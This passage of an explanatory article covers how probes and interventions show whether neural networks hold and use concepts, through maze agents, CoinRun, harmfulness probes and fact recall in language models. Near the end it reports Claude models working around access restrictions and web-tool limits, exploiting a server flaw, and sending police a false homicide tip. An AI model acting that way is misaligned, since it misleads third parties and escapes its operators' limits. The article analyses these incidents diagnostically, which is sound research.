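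Chew and Wang (2026), in *Deep Attention Reweighting*, traced much of this mixing to the averaging step before the last layer. Many image networks compute a map for each feature, showing how active it is at each position in the picture, and then average each map into one number. On MNIST-CIFAR dominoes, the core and spurious halves activated the same maps in different places, so the network kept them apart until averaging combined them, just before the layer that Deep Feature Reweighting retrains. Chew and Wang swapped out one half of a picture at a time and measured how much the prediction changed. The core half accounted for 69.9 percent of the total change in the original network and 81.6 percent after last-layer retraining. When they replaced the averaging with a step that learns which positions to emphasize, and trained it together with the last layer on balanced data, the core half's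 share rose to 95.2 percent.

### False positives

A probe has its own trainable weights, so it may learn the task itself instead of reading the answer from the network's activity. Suppose a probe is trained to label each word in a sentence with its part of speech. If the activity identifies the current word, the probe can learn that "walk" is a verb and do well even if the activity contains no information about grammar.

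Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check for this. They give every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, keep that label wherever the word occurs, and train the same kind of probe on these labels. The difference is the probe's selectivity:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A probe that memorizes words does well on both tasks, so it has low selectivity. For part-of-speech labels, Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy, which is one reason to start with a simple classifier.

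A probe can have low selectivity without being at fault. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one type of probe scored about 94 percent on the real labels and 74 percent on the random ones. This made it look less selective than the other probes, but another test in the same paper suggested the opposite. The control assumes that the network's activity contains nothing that helps with random labels, but the activity may identify the word, which makes its random label easy to look up.

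Many studies use a simpler control, which is to shuffle the labels across examples. In *Knowing Before Answering* (2026), accuracy on a three-way task then fell from 69–91 percent to about 33 percent, the rate expected from guessing. A drop to chance helps rule out technical errors, such as test examples leaking into the training data. It provides little evidence about companion features, because nothing in the input predicts shuffled labels.

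To test whether a probe relies on a particular property that accompanies the concept, a control has to preserve that property's relationship to the labels. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether an internal state from a model's written reasoning will restore a correct answer in another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. All 50 probes still outperformed a control that shuffled labels only among states at the same position, which preserves the relationship between position and success.

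The probe can also be tested on an untrained network with the same architecture and random weights. Random weights preserve much of the information in the input, so a probe may recover simple properties even from this network. If the probe does as well there as on the trained network, training did not create the distinction. A classifier trained only on the raw input provides a similar baseline.

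Probes for harmful requests show why these comparisons need data from more than one source. *False Sense of Security* (2025) reports that such probes flagged 40 to 80 percent of the harmless prompts in *XSTest*, which includes harmless requests with alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. It also reports that on unfamiliar data the probes failed in similar ways at the first, middle and last layers. The probes had mainly learned to detect trigger words and the phrasing of instructions.

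*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports better results with probes trained on XSTest itself. It measured AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, where guessing scores 0.5. The probes scored 0.88 to 0.93 on XSTest, while the best classifier that used only the words scored 0.73. On prompts written by other researchers, the probes scored 0.67 to 0.84 and the word classifier 0.64. The probes also flagged 29 to 42 percent of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. They detected something beyond single words, but it was closer to apparent harmfulness than to actual harmfulness. The model's concept of harmfulness may be mis-extended, or the model may represent actual harmfulness in a way that the probes missed.

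### Chess from a new starting position

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, tested whether probes for chess concepts still work in a different setting. They studied a network with 270 million parameters that plays standard chess at grandmaster level without searching ahead. It plays much worse at Chess960, which has the same rules for moving pieces but shuffles the back rank at the start, so memorized openings help little.

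The researchers trained probes for six concepts, such as control of the center and knight outposts (strong, protected squares for a knight), on labeled positions from standard chess. Experts then chose 240 Chess960 positions, 40 for each concept. The most accurate type of probe looked for a small set of neurons that distinguished positions with a concept from positions without it. Its accuracy fell on all six concepts:

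| Concept | Standard chess | Chess960 |
|---|---|---|
| Pawn play in the center | 85.68% | 74.59% |
| Advance of the f, g and h pawns | 84.60% | 75.83% |
| Knight outposts | 83.60% | 72.36% |
| Advance of the a, b and c pawns | 83.29% | 76.53% |
| Open files and diagonals | 78.33% | 71.25% |
| Center control | 77.19% | 72.91% |

Lomasov and colleagues describe a 10 to 20 percent drop in probe accuracy and conclude that the network relies on memorized patterns rather than understanding. But the drops across their three types of probe range from about 1 to 12 percentage points, and most are below 10. Accuracy for the concepts in the table stays well above the 50 percent expected from guessing. The probes therefore seem to have found something that partly carries over to unusual positions, perhaps concepts that fit standard positions better.

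Some of the drop in accuracy may also come from the probes, which were trained only on standard positions, or from harder test positions. Probes trained only on Chess960 positions were even less accurate for several concepts, but they had at most 240 positions to learn from, so this result does not settle the question. It is also unclear how much of the network's poor play these modest drops could explain.

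Accuracy also fell with depth, from roughly 80–85 percent for the clearest concepts in the early layers to 50–65 percent by layer 15 of 18. Lomasov and colleagues interpret this as a drift away from human concepts. But the early layers are close to the raw board, where a probe may be able to read a pawn advance directly from the piece positions. Later layers may have combined the concepts into a preference for a move, or may store them in a form these probes cannot read.

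### False negatives

A probe can miss a concept if the probe is too simple for the way the network encodes it. Suppose one coordinate z of the network's activity is 0 when a concept applies, and +1 or −1 equally often when it does not. If the concept applies half the time, a probe that uses a single cut-off on z is right at most 75 percent of the time. A probe that can square z is always right, because the concept depends only on the size of z.

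The maze agent studied by Arghal and colleagues appears to be a practical example of nonlinear encoding. They used probes to classify a square as the agent, the goal, a wall or open space, given the agent's activity and the square's coordinates. On 11-by-11 grids, a linear probe was right 39.1 percent of the time and a small neural network 75.7 percent, so they conclude that the agent encodes its map nonlinearly.

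The comparison is weaker than it looks, because the linear probe scores each square by adding a term for the activity to a term for the square's coordinates. On any one grid, the activity term is the same for every square, so it cannot change which square the probe picks as the goal. The probe would fail even if the activity encoded the goal's coordinates linearly. A separate linear probe for each square would be a fairer test.

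More powerful probes bring back the risk of false positives, because a large probe might solve the maze itself. Arghal and colleagues checked for this by decoding the agent's next ten moves with probes of one, two and four layers. They argue that if the probes were solving the maze, the largest should do best. The two-layer probe did best overall. Using activity recorded after the agent had reasoned, it predicted the first move 66 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for guessing. Its advantage over the four-layer probe is reassuring but not decisive, because a larger probe can also do worse when it has too little training data.

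Probe results also depend on where and when the activity is recorded. The accuracy of the map fell from about 75 to 60 percent when the agent's activity was read after it had reasoned instead of before. In the math experiment of Kavuri and colleagues, misconceptions became readable 28 to 53 percent of the way through the networks, but the correctness of an answer became readable only at 57 to 96 percent. A developer who probed only a middle layer could wrongly conclude that some of these models had no information about correctness. The data set also limits which concepts a probe can test. Of the 1,604 misconceptions in the math data, only 23 had the 15 examples that the researchers required.

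Goals are harder to detect than maps. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two simple classification tasks. They then trained linear and nonlinear probes to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. Both kinds of probe did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that many different sets of weights can serve the same goal, so a goal leaves no distinctive pattern in the weights.

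The experiment does not establish that conclusion. A network's weights determine its behavior, so if the two groups of networks behave differently, some method must be able to tell their weights apart. The probes may have failed because networks that compute the same function can have very different raw weights, for example when they have the same internal units in a different order. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that the probes' own biases could be responsible. Their experiment also does not test internal activity, which most probes use. The internal activity of Arghal and colleagues' agent did reveal roughly where the goal square was. But an agent could represent that square without trying to reach it, so even locating it perfectly would not identify the agent's goal.

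### What each result licenses

A positive result supports only the claim that a classifier of a given complexity can recover the concept from a given layer on a given kind of data. *Excess Separability* (2026), which summarizes earlier work on probes, adds that accuracy is meaningful only when compared with a stated control. Even a well-controlled result doesn't show whether the model uses the concept or whether the concept is mis-extended, as in the heron example. Last-layer retraining goes somewhat further, because it shows that the network can give the right answers with a different readout.

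A negative result shows only that this kind of probe did not find the concept in the layers and data it covered. The case for a missing concept is stronger if nonlinear probes also fail, if they fail at every layer, and if the same method succeeds on a similar network that has the concept. The Dominoes results meet the last condition. Retraining the last layer recovered the distinction between cars and trucks when the digit matched the label in 99 percent of training pictures, so its failure at 100 percent probably reflects a change in the network rather than a weakness of the method. A developer could reasonably conclude that the last layer's input lacks a usable distinction between cars and trucks, but would have to probe the earlier layers before concluding that the whole network lacks it.

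## Testing whether the concept drives the behavior

A probe can find a concept that the later layers don't use. If the bird classifier's readout has weights w = (0, 1) for shape and background, a probe on the shape coordinate identifies every bird correctly, but changing that coordinate never changes the classifier's output. To find out whether a concept drives behavior, a developer has to change the activity that carries it and see whether the output changes.

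Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, compared the directions that can be read in a language model with those that influence its behavior when it is instructed to tell the truth or deceive. They divided the model's activity into sparse autoencoder latents, directions that an algorithm finds automatically and that often match concepts people can understand. Intervening on the latents closest to a truthfulness probe's direction flipped the model's behavior 6.1 percent of the time. When the researchers also considered how active the latents were in choosing them, the rate was 17.6 percent.

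Activity can also affect a model's behavior when probes recover little about the concept from it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines an image network that counts objects. In the middle layers, replacing the activity at the objects' positions flipped answers, even though probes recovered little about the count from it. In the last layer, probes could read the count from the activity at those positions, but replacing it no longer affected the answer.

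### Swapping, removing and steering

Let h be a layer's activity for one input, h′ its activity for another, and v a unit vector that a probe associates with the concept. The table lists three common interventions. Each needs a matched control, because almost any large change to a network's activity will affect its output.

| Intervention | New activity | What an effect suggests | Matched control |
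|---|---|---|---|
| Swap | Part of h′ in place of the same part of h | This part carries information that affects the output | Swap from an input with the same value of the concept |
| Remove | h − (v·h)v | The network needs this direction on these inputs | Remove another direction along which activity varies as much |
| Steer | h + αv | This direction is enough to change behavior in this context | Steer equally far along a random direction or a rival concept's direction |

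Removal is the older test for language models. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes how Elazar and colleagues located a feature with a linear probe, removed its directions and measured the change in performance. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) cautions that removal shows only that a feature was necessary under the tested conditions, and that steering may bypass the computation that normally produces the feature. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) uses all three interventions to study whether a language model represents the correctness of an answer. Its steering controls are a random direction and the part of that direction perpendicular to the probe's direction.

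For a linear readout with weights w, steering changes the score by α(w·v), and removal changes it by −(v·h)(w·v). Both effects are zero when w·v = 0, no matter how well v separates the examples.

A probe can make an unused concept look influential if it has also picked up a correlated feature. If background always matches shape in the probe's training data, the probe may learn v = (1, 1)/√2, an equal mixture of the two. For a classifier that uses only background, with w = (0, 1), steering by α along v changes the score by about 0.71α. The whole effect comes from background, even though shape appears to drive the answer. Comparing v with a random direction would not reveal this mistake, since the random direction would probably have a smaller effect.

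Steering toward a rival concept is a stricter control. *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (2026) compares how one framework's vector and its rival's affect the same score. The vectors were interchangeable, so an effect from one of them does not show that the model uses that particular framework.

### The agent that sometimes ignores the cheese

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) reports the most detailed test of a misgeneralized goal. The test used one of the maze agents from the earlier experiments, which Langosco and colleagues had trained with the cheese somewhere in the top right 5-by-5 region. The agent ran in about 5,000 mazes with the cheese outside that region. Each maze had a decision square, where the path to the cheese splits from the path to the top right corner.

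The agent reached the cheese in 71.4 percent of these mazes, so that is the accuracy of always predicting success. A regression on three distances was 82.4 percent accurate. The agent was more likely to ignore cheese that was far from the corner or from the decision square. Straight-line distance from the decision square mattered even after the researchers accounted for the number of steps, although only the steps should matter to a good maze solver. Mini and colleagues conclude that the agent has more than one goal and that visual closeness helps activate its pursuit of cheese.

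They then looked for activity inside the network that tracked the cheese's location. About halfway through the network, its activity consists of 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid that roughly corresponds to the maze. They inspected the channels visually and found 11 with positive activity near the cheese wherever they placed it.

The researchers used a swap test to check whether the 11 channels affected the agent's choices. In 200 mazes, they replaced the channels' activity with activity from another maze. When the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, the agent's most likely move at the decision square changed in 40 percent of cases. When the cheese was in the same place, the move changed in 11 percent. The same-place swaps changed the walls but kept the cheese's location, so the difference of 29 percentage points is evidence that the agent uses the location.

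A better ceiling than 100 percent for the 40 percent figure would be how often moving the real cheese to the new location changes the agent's move. Even moving the real cheese may not change the move, because the new location may lie in the same direction as the old one, or the agent may be heading for the corner anyway. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), which concerns models that control robots, includes such a comparison in its definition of steerability: steering should produce the same actions as a real change in the input.

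Another control gave a weaker result. Averaged over every open square in 30 mazes, swapping the 11 channels changed the agent's move probabilities by 1.26 percent when the cheese's location was random and 0.88 percent when it was the same. For 11 other channels chosen at random, the figures were 0.54 and 0.60 percent. Only the cheese channels showed the expected sensitivity to location, but about 70 percent of their effect remained when the location matched, so they probably carry other information too. The average also includes many squares where the cheese's location hardly affects the best move.

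Mini and colleagues could even redirect the agent by changing one of the 32,768 numbers at this layer. They set a single activation in one cheese channel to +5.5, and the agent often went to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. To measure this, they removed the cheese and computed the geometric mean of the agent's move probabilities along the shortest path to each target:

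P = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

In 13-by-13 mazes, the per-step probability P averaged 0.647 for the single edit and 0.695 for edits to all 11 channels. If every step had the average probability, the agent would follow a ten-step path without deviating about 1.3 percent of the time with the single edit and about 2.6 percent with all 11 channels edited. Placing real cheese at the target worked better than any edit, so the network probably has other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers did not find. Targets far from the route to the top right corner were harder to reach.

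Another experiment bears on why the agent ignores cheese. The researchers recorded the activity with and without cheese in a maze and called the difference the cheese vector. Subtracting this vector made the agent much less likely to head for the cheese, often as if the cheese were invisible. Adding it had no effect, which suggests that a faint cheese signal at this layer was not the only problem. However, the signal's effect may already have been at its maximum, or the vector may not have matched what later layers respond to.

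The agent clearly represents the cheese and uses its location in many mazes, so a misused concept is the best diagnosis for at least some of its failures. But the swap test combines mazes where the agent pursued the cheese with mazes where it did not, so it does not show whether the cheese signal is equally good in the mazes where the agent fails. It also does not explain how the agent comes to choose the corner over the cheese.

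*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* examines a channel near the end of the same network that is highly active when the path to the cheese leads up, provided that the cheese is in the training region. When the cheese is elsewhere, the channel often points to the top right corner instead, and the agent still follows it. This resembles a mis-extended concept that means "the way to the cheese" in familiar mazes and sometimes "the way to the corner" in others. Setting the channel to zero raised the agent's success from 40 to 52 percent in 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom right corner. This confirms that the channel makes the agent go up, but any edit that discouraged upward moves might help in these mazes, because the agent starts in the bottom left corner and rarely needs to go up.

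### Detected less, or counting for less

An agent may appear to have a strange preference because it cannot detect one of its options. Langosco and colleagues' other maze agent, which had learned to reach a yellow line, chose a yellow gem over a red line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents in a simpler version of this maze. The agent receives an image as separate red, green and blue values, and yellow is a mixture of red and green, so an agent can learn to find the yellow line from the green values alone. Such an agent could not detect a red line on a black background, and would go to the gem without weighing color against shape.

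Across 100 agents that differed only in their random starting conditions, an agent's choice between a red and a green line predicted its choice between the yellow gem and the red line, with an R² of 0.56. This supports the explanation but leaves 44 percent of the variation unexplained. Ramanauskas and Şimşek inferred the explanation from behavior, without intervening on the agents' internal activity.

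The same question arises for the CoinRun agent, which runs past a coin that is not in its usual place. jbkjr and Langosco (2021), in *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, studied it with attribution, a method that divides a network's output among the internal features that contributed to it. Here the output was the critic's estimate of future reward. In its simplest form, the contribution of a coin feature is

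c = a × g

where a is the activity of the feature and g is the sensitivity of the estimate to that activity. In ordinary levels, the coin contributed positively. When the researchers moved it, it generally no longer did.

jbkjr and Langosco also searched for the features that mattered most. In ordinary levels, one feature clearly detected coins. In levels with moved coins, several features responded to coins, some of them together with buzzsaws or colored ground. None seemed to detect a coin regardless of its surroundings. They call these results somewhat inconclusive.

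In a comment on the study, Jacob Hilton, who had helped the researchers with the attribution tools, gave two possible reasons for a weaker contribution. The coin feature may be less active because the early part of the network responds differently, or it may affect the critic less because the later part responds differently. He thought both were probably involved and suggested checking.

When a feature contributes little to a network's behavior, the concept may be either missing or misused. Suppose the coin feature has a = 2 and g = 0.05 in an ordinary level, so it contributes a × g = 0.10, but it contributes only 0.01 in a level where the coin has been moved. If a has fallen to 0.2, the network barely detects the moved coin, and the concept is nearly missing or applies only to coins in familiar surroundings. If g has fallen to 0.005, the network detects the coin as well as before but gives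 it little weight, so the concept is misused. Setting a to 2 separates the two cases, because the contribution returns to 0.10 in the first and stays at 0.01 in the second.

The network's weights are the same in both levels, so g can fall only because the rest of the activity is different. For example, a later layer might respond to a coin only when it is next to a wall. The network has the concept of a coin before that layer and misuses it, but after that layer the activity may distinguish only "coin beside a wall" from everything else, and the general concept of a coin would be missing when probed.

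Hilton also identified two problems with the comparison. The network was trained on an older version of CoinRun, so the test levels differed from its training levels in more than the coin's position. The researchers had also used the test levels to choose which features to examine, so they might have missed a coin feature that contributed little in those levels. He suggested choosing the features in the unmodified levels and then measuring their contributions in the modified ones.

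A decisive experiment could build on this suggestion:

1. In ordinary levels, find the direction that best separates pairs of frames that are identical except for the coin. Measure activity along it for coins beside the end wall and coins elsewhere.
2. Copy the coin activity from a frame with the coin beside the wall to the position of a moved coin. Measure the changes in the critic's estimate and in the probabilities of the agent's moves, since the critic does not choose the moves.
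3. As controls, copy activity from the same part of the frame without a coin, and make an equally large change along another object's direction.
4. Remove the coin activity in ordinary levels, to check whether it affected the agent even there.

If moved coins produce weak activity and copying in the stronger activity makes the agent go to them, detection is at fault. If the activity is already strong and the copy makes no difference, the later layers are not using it. If the activity is weak and the copy makes no difference, both detection and the later layers may be at fault.

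Nobody appears to have published this experiment. Langosco and colleagues' comparison of scenes with and without a coin comes closest, but it measures only the combined effect of detection and weight. Their map of how sensitive the critic's estimates were to each part of the image has the same limitation. It showed that the estimates were at least as sensitive to the end wall as to the coin.

### How interventions mislead

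An intervention can change behavior simply by damaging the network. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) checks for this by dividing the drop in the target feature by the average change in all other features. A ratio near 1 means the intervention affected the target about as much as it affected the other features. The maze agent passes an informal version of this test, because after an edit it still moves competently through the maze but goes to a different place.

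Backup mechanisms cause the opposite error, in which removing a concept has little effect even though the model relies on it. *Many Are My Names* (2026) explains that other latents may carry the same information as the removed one, and that a language model may recover the information from another position in the text. Real cheese steers the maze agent more effectively than edits to all 11 channels do, and this unexplained difference suggests that the agent has such backups.

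Some null results come from mistakes in the procedure. The steering code in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* originally treated a larger positive value as always meaning more of the feature. In one test model the direction was reversed, so the code pushed the output into a range where the network clips it, and the measured effect was exactly zero. A developer who finds no effect should therefore check that the same method can change behavior through another concept or layer.

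The strength of an intervention matters too. *Located but Not Releasable* (2026) describes a place in a network where stronger steering steadily increased the effect on behavior but never produced the full behavior. A test at only one strength could have suggested either that this place drives the behavior or that it doesn't.

Strong steering can also push a network into states that never occur naturally. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target* studies an agent that collects keys and a gem. Without intervention, the agent went for the blue key first 93 percent of the time. Adding 4.8 to every activation in one layer sent it to the green key 94 percent of the time, and subtracting 5.8 sent it to the red key 52 percent of the time. Most edits at a single location worked only with values beyond the 99.9th percentile of normal activity. The author warns that steering may exploit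 a different mechanism from the one that normally selects the target. Setting activity to zero in selected regions reliably kept the agent out of them. Because zero is within the normal range, this result is better evidence of how the agent normally chooses.

### Combining the two tests

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a convincing positive result. The researchers used probes to find how an agent in a box-pushing game represents its planned moves. They then added the representation of a longer route, and the agent usually took that route. Interventions using directions from random probes succeeded much less often.

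Results are often less clear-cut. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) found that probes could recover relations between broader and narrower concepts in four models, with accuracies from about 0.5 to 0.9. In two Llama models, the corresponding directions also fairly strongly influenced the words the models predicted. In Qwen3 14B, the probes were often reasonably accurate, but the directions influenced predictions only weakly. Whether a model "uses" a concept therefore depends partly on how large an effect the developer requires.

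| Verdict | Probe | Intervention | Likely diagnosis | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present and used | Finds the concept and beats its controls | Changes behavior more than the matched control | Misused if the model gives the concept too little weight or applies it in the wrong place; mis-extended if the probe fails on unusual cases | The cheese's location in the maze agent |
| Present and unused | Finds the concept and beats its controls | Has no effect at several strengths, although the method works elsewhere in the network | Misused, because the model ignores the concept | The count in the last layer of the image network, though earlier layers do use it |
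| Absent | Fails at every layer, including nonlinear probes, but works on a similar network that has the concept | Swaps between inputs that differ only in the concept have no effect | Missing | Cars and trucks in the dominoes with a perfect correlation, so far only for the last layer |
| Unclear | Gives mixed results, or fails although a swap changes behavior | Works only at abnormal strengths, or no better than the control | Open | The coin in the CoinRun agent |

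A concept can be present and used without working properly. The maze agent uses the cheese's location but still goes to the corner in some mazes, so a developer should repeat both tests on the inputs where the model fails.

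## Telling absent from unused knowledge when only outputs are visible

Most people who use a commercial language model see only its replies, so they can't probe or steer its internals. They can still look for the cause of an error by testing the same knowledge under different conditions. If the model succeeds under some conditions, it probably has the knowledge but sometimes fails to use it. If it fails under all of them, the knowledge may be missing.

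Researchers have developed this approach mainly with facts, which are simpler than concepts. A question about a fact usually has one correct answer, but a concept covers an open-ended range of cases, and a model that correctly identifies ducks and sparrows as birds may be wrong about herons. Researchers can also often find a text that probably taught the model a fact and use it to recreate the training conditions, but no single text serves this purpose for a concept. The basic logic still applies to concepts. Success under favorable conditions is evidence that the model has the knowledge, and success under varied conditions is evidence that it can use it reliably.

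### Facts that a model stores but cannot recall

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) tested 13 language models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. Each fact links a subject to an object that the source text mentions later. One such fact is that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. A direct question asks for the club, and a reverse question asks for the band.

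The researchers collected eight answers to each question q, and another language model graded them. The grade for a question is

g(q) = c / (c + i)

where c is the number of correct answers and i the number of incorrect ones. Answers that are only partly right, or that the grader cannot judge, don't count. A model passes a question if its grade is above 0.5.

A model *encodes* a fact if it passes at least one of two tasks that resemble its training. In one task, it receives the source text up to the point where the object appears, typically about 100 words, and must complete the statement. In the other, a direct question replaces the last sentence. The model must answer immediately, because reasoning might let it work out a fact it had not stored.

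A model *knows* a fact if it passes all four of a set of questions that omit the source text. Two are direct and two are reverse, each in a different phrasing. Calderon and colleagues asked these questions both with and without "thinking", in which the model generates intermediate reasoning before it answers. Combining the results gives five profiles:

| Profile | Encodes the fact | Knows it without thinking | Knows it with thinking | Likely diagnosis |
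|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes | Usually | No failure |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | No | Yes | Present but hard to reach |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | No | Present but unused |
| Inference without encoding | No | No | Yes | Inferred, guessed, or missed by the encoding tasks |
| Encoding failure | No | No | No | Missing |

The strongest models tested, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, encoded 95 to 98 percent of the facts. They failed to recall 25 to 33 percent without thinking and 11 to 12 percent with it, so most of their errors concerned facts they had encoded. In contrast, the 1-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 failed to encode 85 percent of the facts, compared with 23 percent for the 27-billion-parameter version. The same wrong answer is therefore more likely to reflect missing knowledge in a small model than in a large one.

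Thinking gives a model no outside information, so the facts it helps the model recall are good evidence that some of the knowledge was present but unused. In models trained to reason before answering, thinking recovered 40 to 65 percent of the encoded facts that they could not recall directly, but only 5 to 20 percent of the facts they had not encoded. Calderon and colleagues conclude that thinking mainly helps models retrieve stored facts. They acknowledge that inference could explain part of the difference, because a model that lacks a fact may also lack the related facts it would need to infer it.

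Recall also depended on how well known a fact was. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 99.5 percent of facts from the most-viewed fifth of pages and 94.5 percent from the least-viewed fifth. It directly recalled 84.6 percent of the popular facts it had encoded and 63.3 percent of the obscure ones. Calderon and colleagues infer that obscure facts are mostly stored but hard to recall.

This inference is less secure than it looks, because a model has to pass only one of two tasks to encode a fact but all four questions to know it. Suppose a model answers any question about a popular fact correctly 90 percent of the time and any question about an obscure fact correctly 70 percent of the time, regardless of context or wording. If its answers are independent, it gets at least five out of eight right with probability 0.995 for the popular fact and 0.806 for the obscure one. The probabilities of meeting the two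 definitions are then:

| | Popular fact | Obscure fact |
|---|---|---|
| Encodes: passes at least one of two tasks | 1.00 | 1 − 0.194² ≈ 0.96 |
| Knows: passes all four questions | 0.995⁴ ≈ 0.98 | 0.806⁴ ≈ 0.42 |

The gap is small for encoding and large for recall, even though the source text makes no difference to this imaginary model. The effect shrinks if a model tends to get all eight answers to a question right or all eight wrong. Calderon and colleagues report that their findings hold at other thresholds, but changing the threshold does not remove the asymmetry. Comparing accuracy on the same direct question with and without the source text would be fairer.

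A model may also pass the encoding tasks without having stored the fact, because 100 words of context can help it guess. The researchers tried to choose objects that were hard to guess. A developer could estimate how much guessing remains by running the completion task on articles about events after the model's training ended.

A model can have a fact but be unable to recall it when the question is reversed. GPT-5 recalled 82.9 percent of encoded facts when asked directly and 74 percent when asked in reverse. In multiple-choice tests, however, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones for any of the 13 models. Calderon and colleagues conclude that the models have the association in both directions but struggle to recall it in reverse. A link in one direction might be enough to explain the multiple-choice results, though. If a question asks which band played its first gig at a certain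 club, and the options include Oasis, the model can recall where Oasis first played and match that to the club. In either case the model has the fact, but a developer who asked only the open-ended reverse question might conclude that it was missing.

These results cover only simple facts from Wikipedia, and models may more often lack obscure facts from other sources. The full set of tests cost about $500 for one of the strongest models, so a developer could afford to repeat them on facts that matter to a particular product.

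### Whether the cause predicts the cure

If the distinction is useful, missing and unused knowledge should respond to different remedies. Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, tested this on three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They collected six short answers to each trivia question, one by always choosing the most probable next word and five by sampling with some randomness. If none of the six contained the correct answer, they classified the model's error as ignorance. If all six did, they assumed the model knew the answer. They left out questions where only some of the six did.

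The researchers then asked the known questions again with prompts that might cause wrong answers. In the mildest, they asked for factual and precise answers. In another, they wrote the request in the voice of an invented character, and in a third they introduced Bob, a weak student who only needed to pass a test. They began the harshest with three wrong answers to other questions. Across these prompts, the models got 4 to 24 percent of the known questions wrong. For instance, Llama 3.1 8B originally named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but changed its answer to the Arctic fox when asked to be factual.

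Finally, Simhi and colleagues added an instruction to be factual and precise despite any problems in the text. They tested it on 500 errors of each type for each model and question set. It corrected 9 to 51 percent of the errors that models made despite knowing the answer, but only about 1 to 3 percent of the errors they made from ignorance.

Part of this difference comes from how the researchers selected the errors. The model had answered the known questions correctly under one prompt and incorrectly under another, so any change to the prompt had a reasonable chance of restoring the right answer. Simhi and colleagues found that other wordings of the instruction worked just as well. Adding neutral text of the same length instead would show how much the request for accuracy itself contributed.

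The result is still useful in practice, because six answers take little compute to generate and can predict whether rewording a prompt is worth trying. If the model doesn't know the fact, it needs a different remedy, such as a reference source or the option to decline to answer. Even when the model does know the fact, rewording helps only to a limited extent, since about half or more of those errors remained in every condition.

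Six wrong answers are also weak evidence that a fact is missing. If a model gives the right answer in 10 percent of samples, all five random samples will miss it 59 percent of the time (0.9⁵), and the most probable answer will usually be wrong too. A model that succeeds on each sample with probability p will fail n times in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. With 95 percent confidence, five failures rule out only success rates above about 45 percent, and ruling out rates above 1 percent takes about 300 failures in a row.

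Taking more samples won't help if the prompt prevents recall. Simhi and colleagues asked short questions without the source text, so by Calderon and colleagues' standard they were testing knowledge rather than encoding. Some of the facts they classified as unknown may have been encoded. Their low repair rate shows that one kind of instruction recovered few of those facts, but a stronger aid, such as the original context or time to reason, might have recovered more.

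The questions that Simhi and colleagues left out are harder to diagnose. The researchers describe knowledge as a spectrum, from little or no association between question and answer to a strong one. A model that answers a question correctly three times out of six has some association, but its errors could come from a weak memory, a poor prompt or both. For these questions, a developer can report how the success rate changes with context and reasoning, which is more informative than assigning every error to one of two categories.

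### From facts to conduct

An agent that breaks a rule may be unable to tell that the action is forbidden, or it may be able to tell but act anyway. A developer can test whether the agent can tell by giving it the same evidence outside the task and asking whether the action is forbidden. To test whether the agent uses that knowledge during the task, the developer can change the evidence or the rule, rerun the task, and see whether its behavior changes.

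Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of unintended action by its Claude models. The models ran commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used URL-shortening services to get around a web-fetching tool's limits. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal.

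When an agent works around a restriction, this suggests that the restriction affected its behavior, but not that the agent treated it as a prohibition. A competent agent would also look for another route if a link were broken. A developer could therefore compare how the agent responds to a page that fails to load and to a page that its instructions forbid. If it looks for another route equally often in both cases, it either can't tell a rule from a technical fault or ignores the difference. Asking it to sort such cases in a separate conversation would help determine which.

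The form submission is harder to interpret. On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was performing example tasks on random web pages, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). On a page about an unsolved homicide, it sent Philadelphia police a tip in which it claimed to recall someone "matching the description", although the website gave no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model's instructions banned several actions, including entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but did not ban submitting forms in general.

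The model may not have connected a false tip with harm, or it may have made the connection and given it too little weight. Its concept of "destructive" may also be too narrow, covering damage to a website but not a waste of police time. The text of the tip is consistent with all three explanations. If the same model classified invented police tips as destructive when asked in a separate conversation, a missing concept would be less likely. The developer could then rerun the task with an explicit ban on false statements to see whether the model follows a clearer rule.

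### Editing the evidence and running the agent again

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment that used tests of this kind to examine four earlier incidents. In each incident, a Claude model was trying to retrieve a hidden piece of data in a cybersecurity exercise. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the model connected to the real internet.

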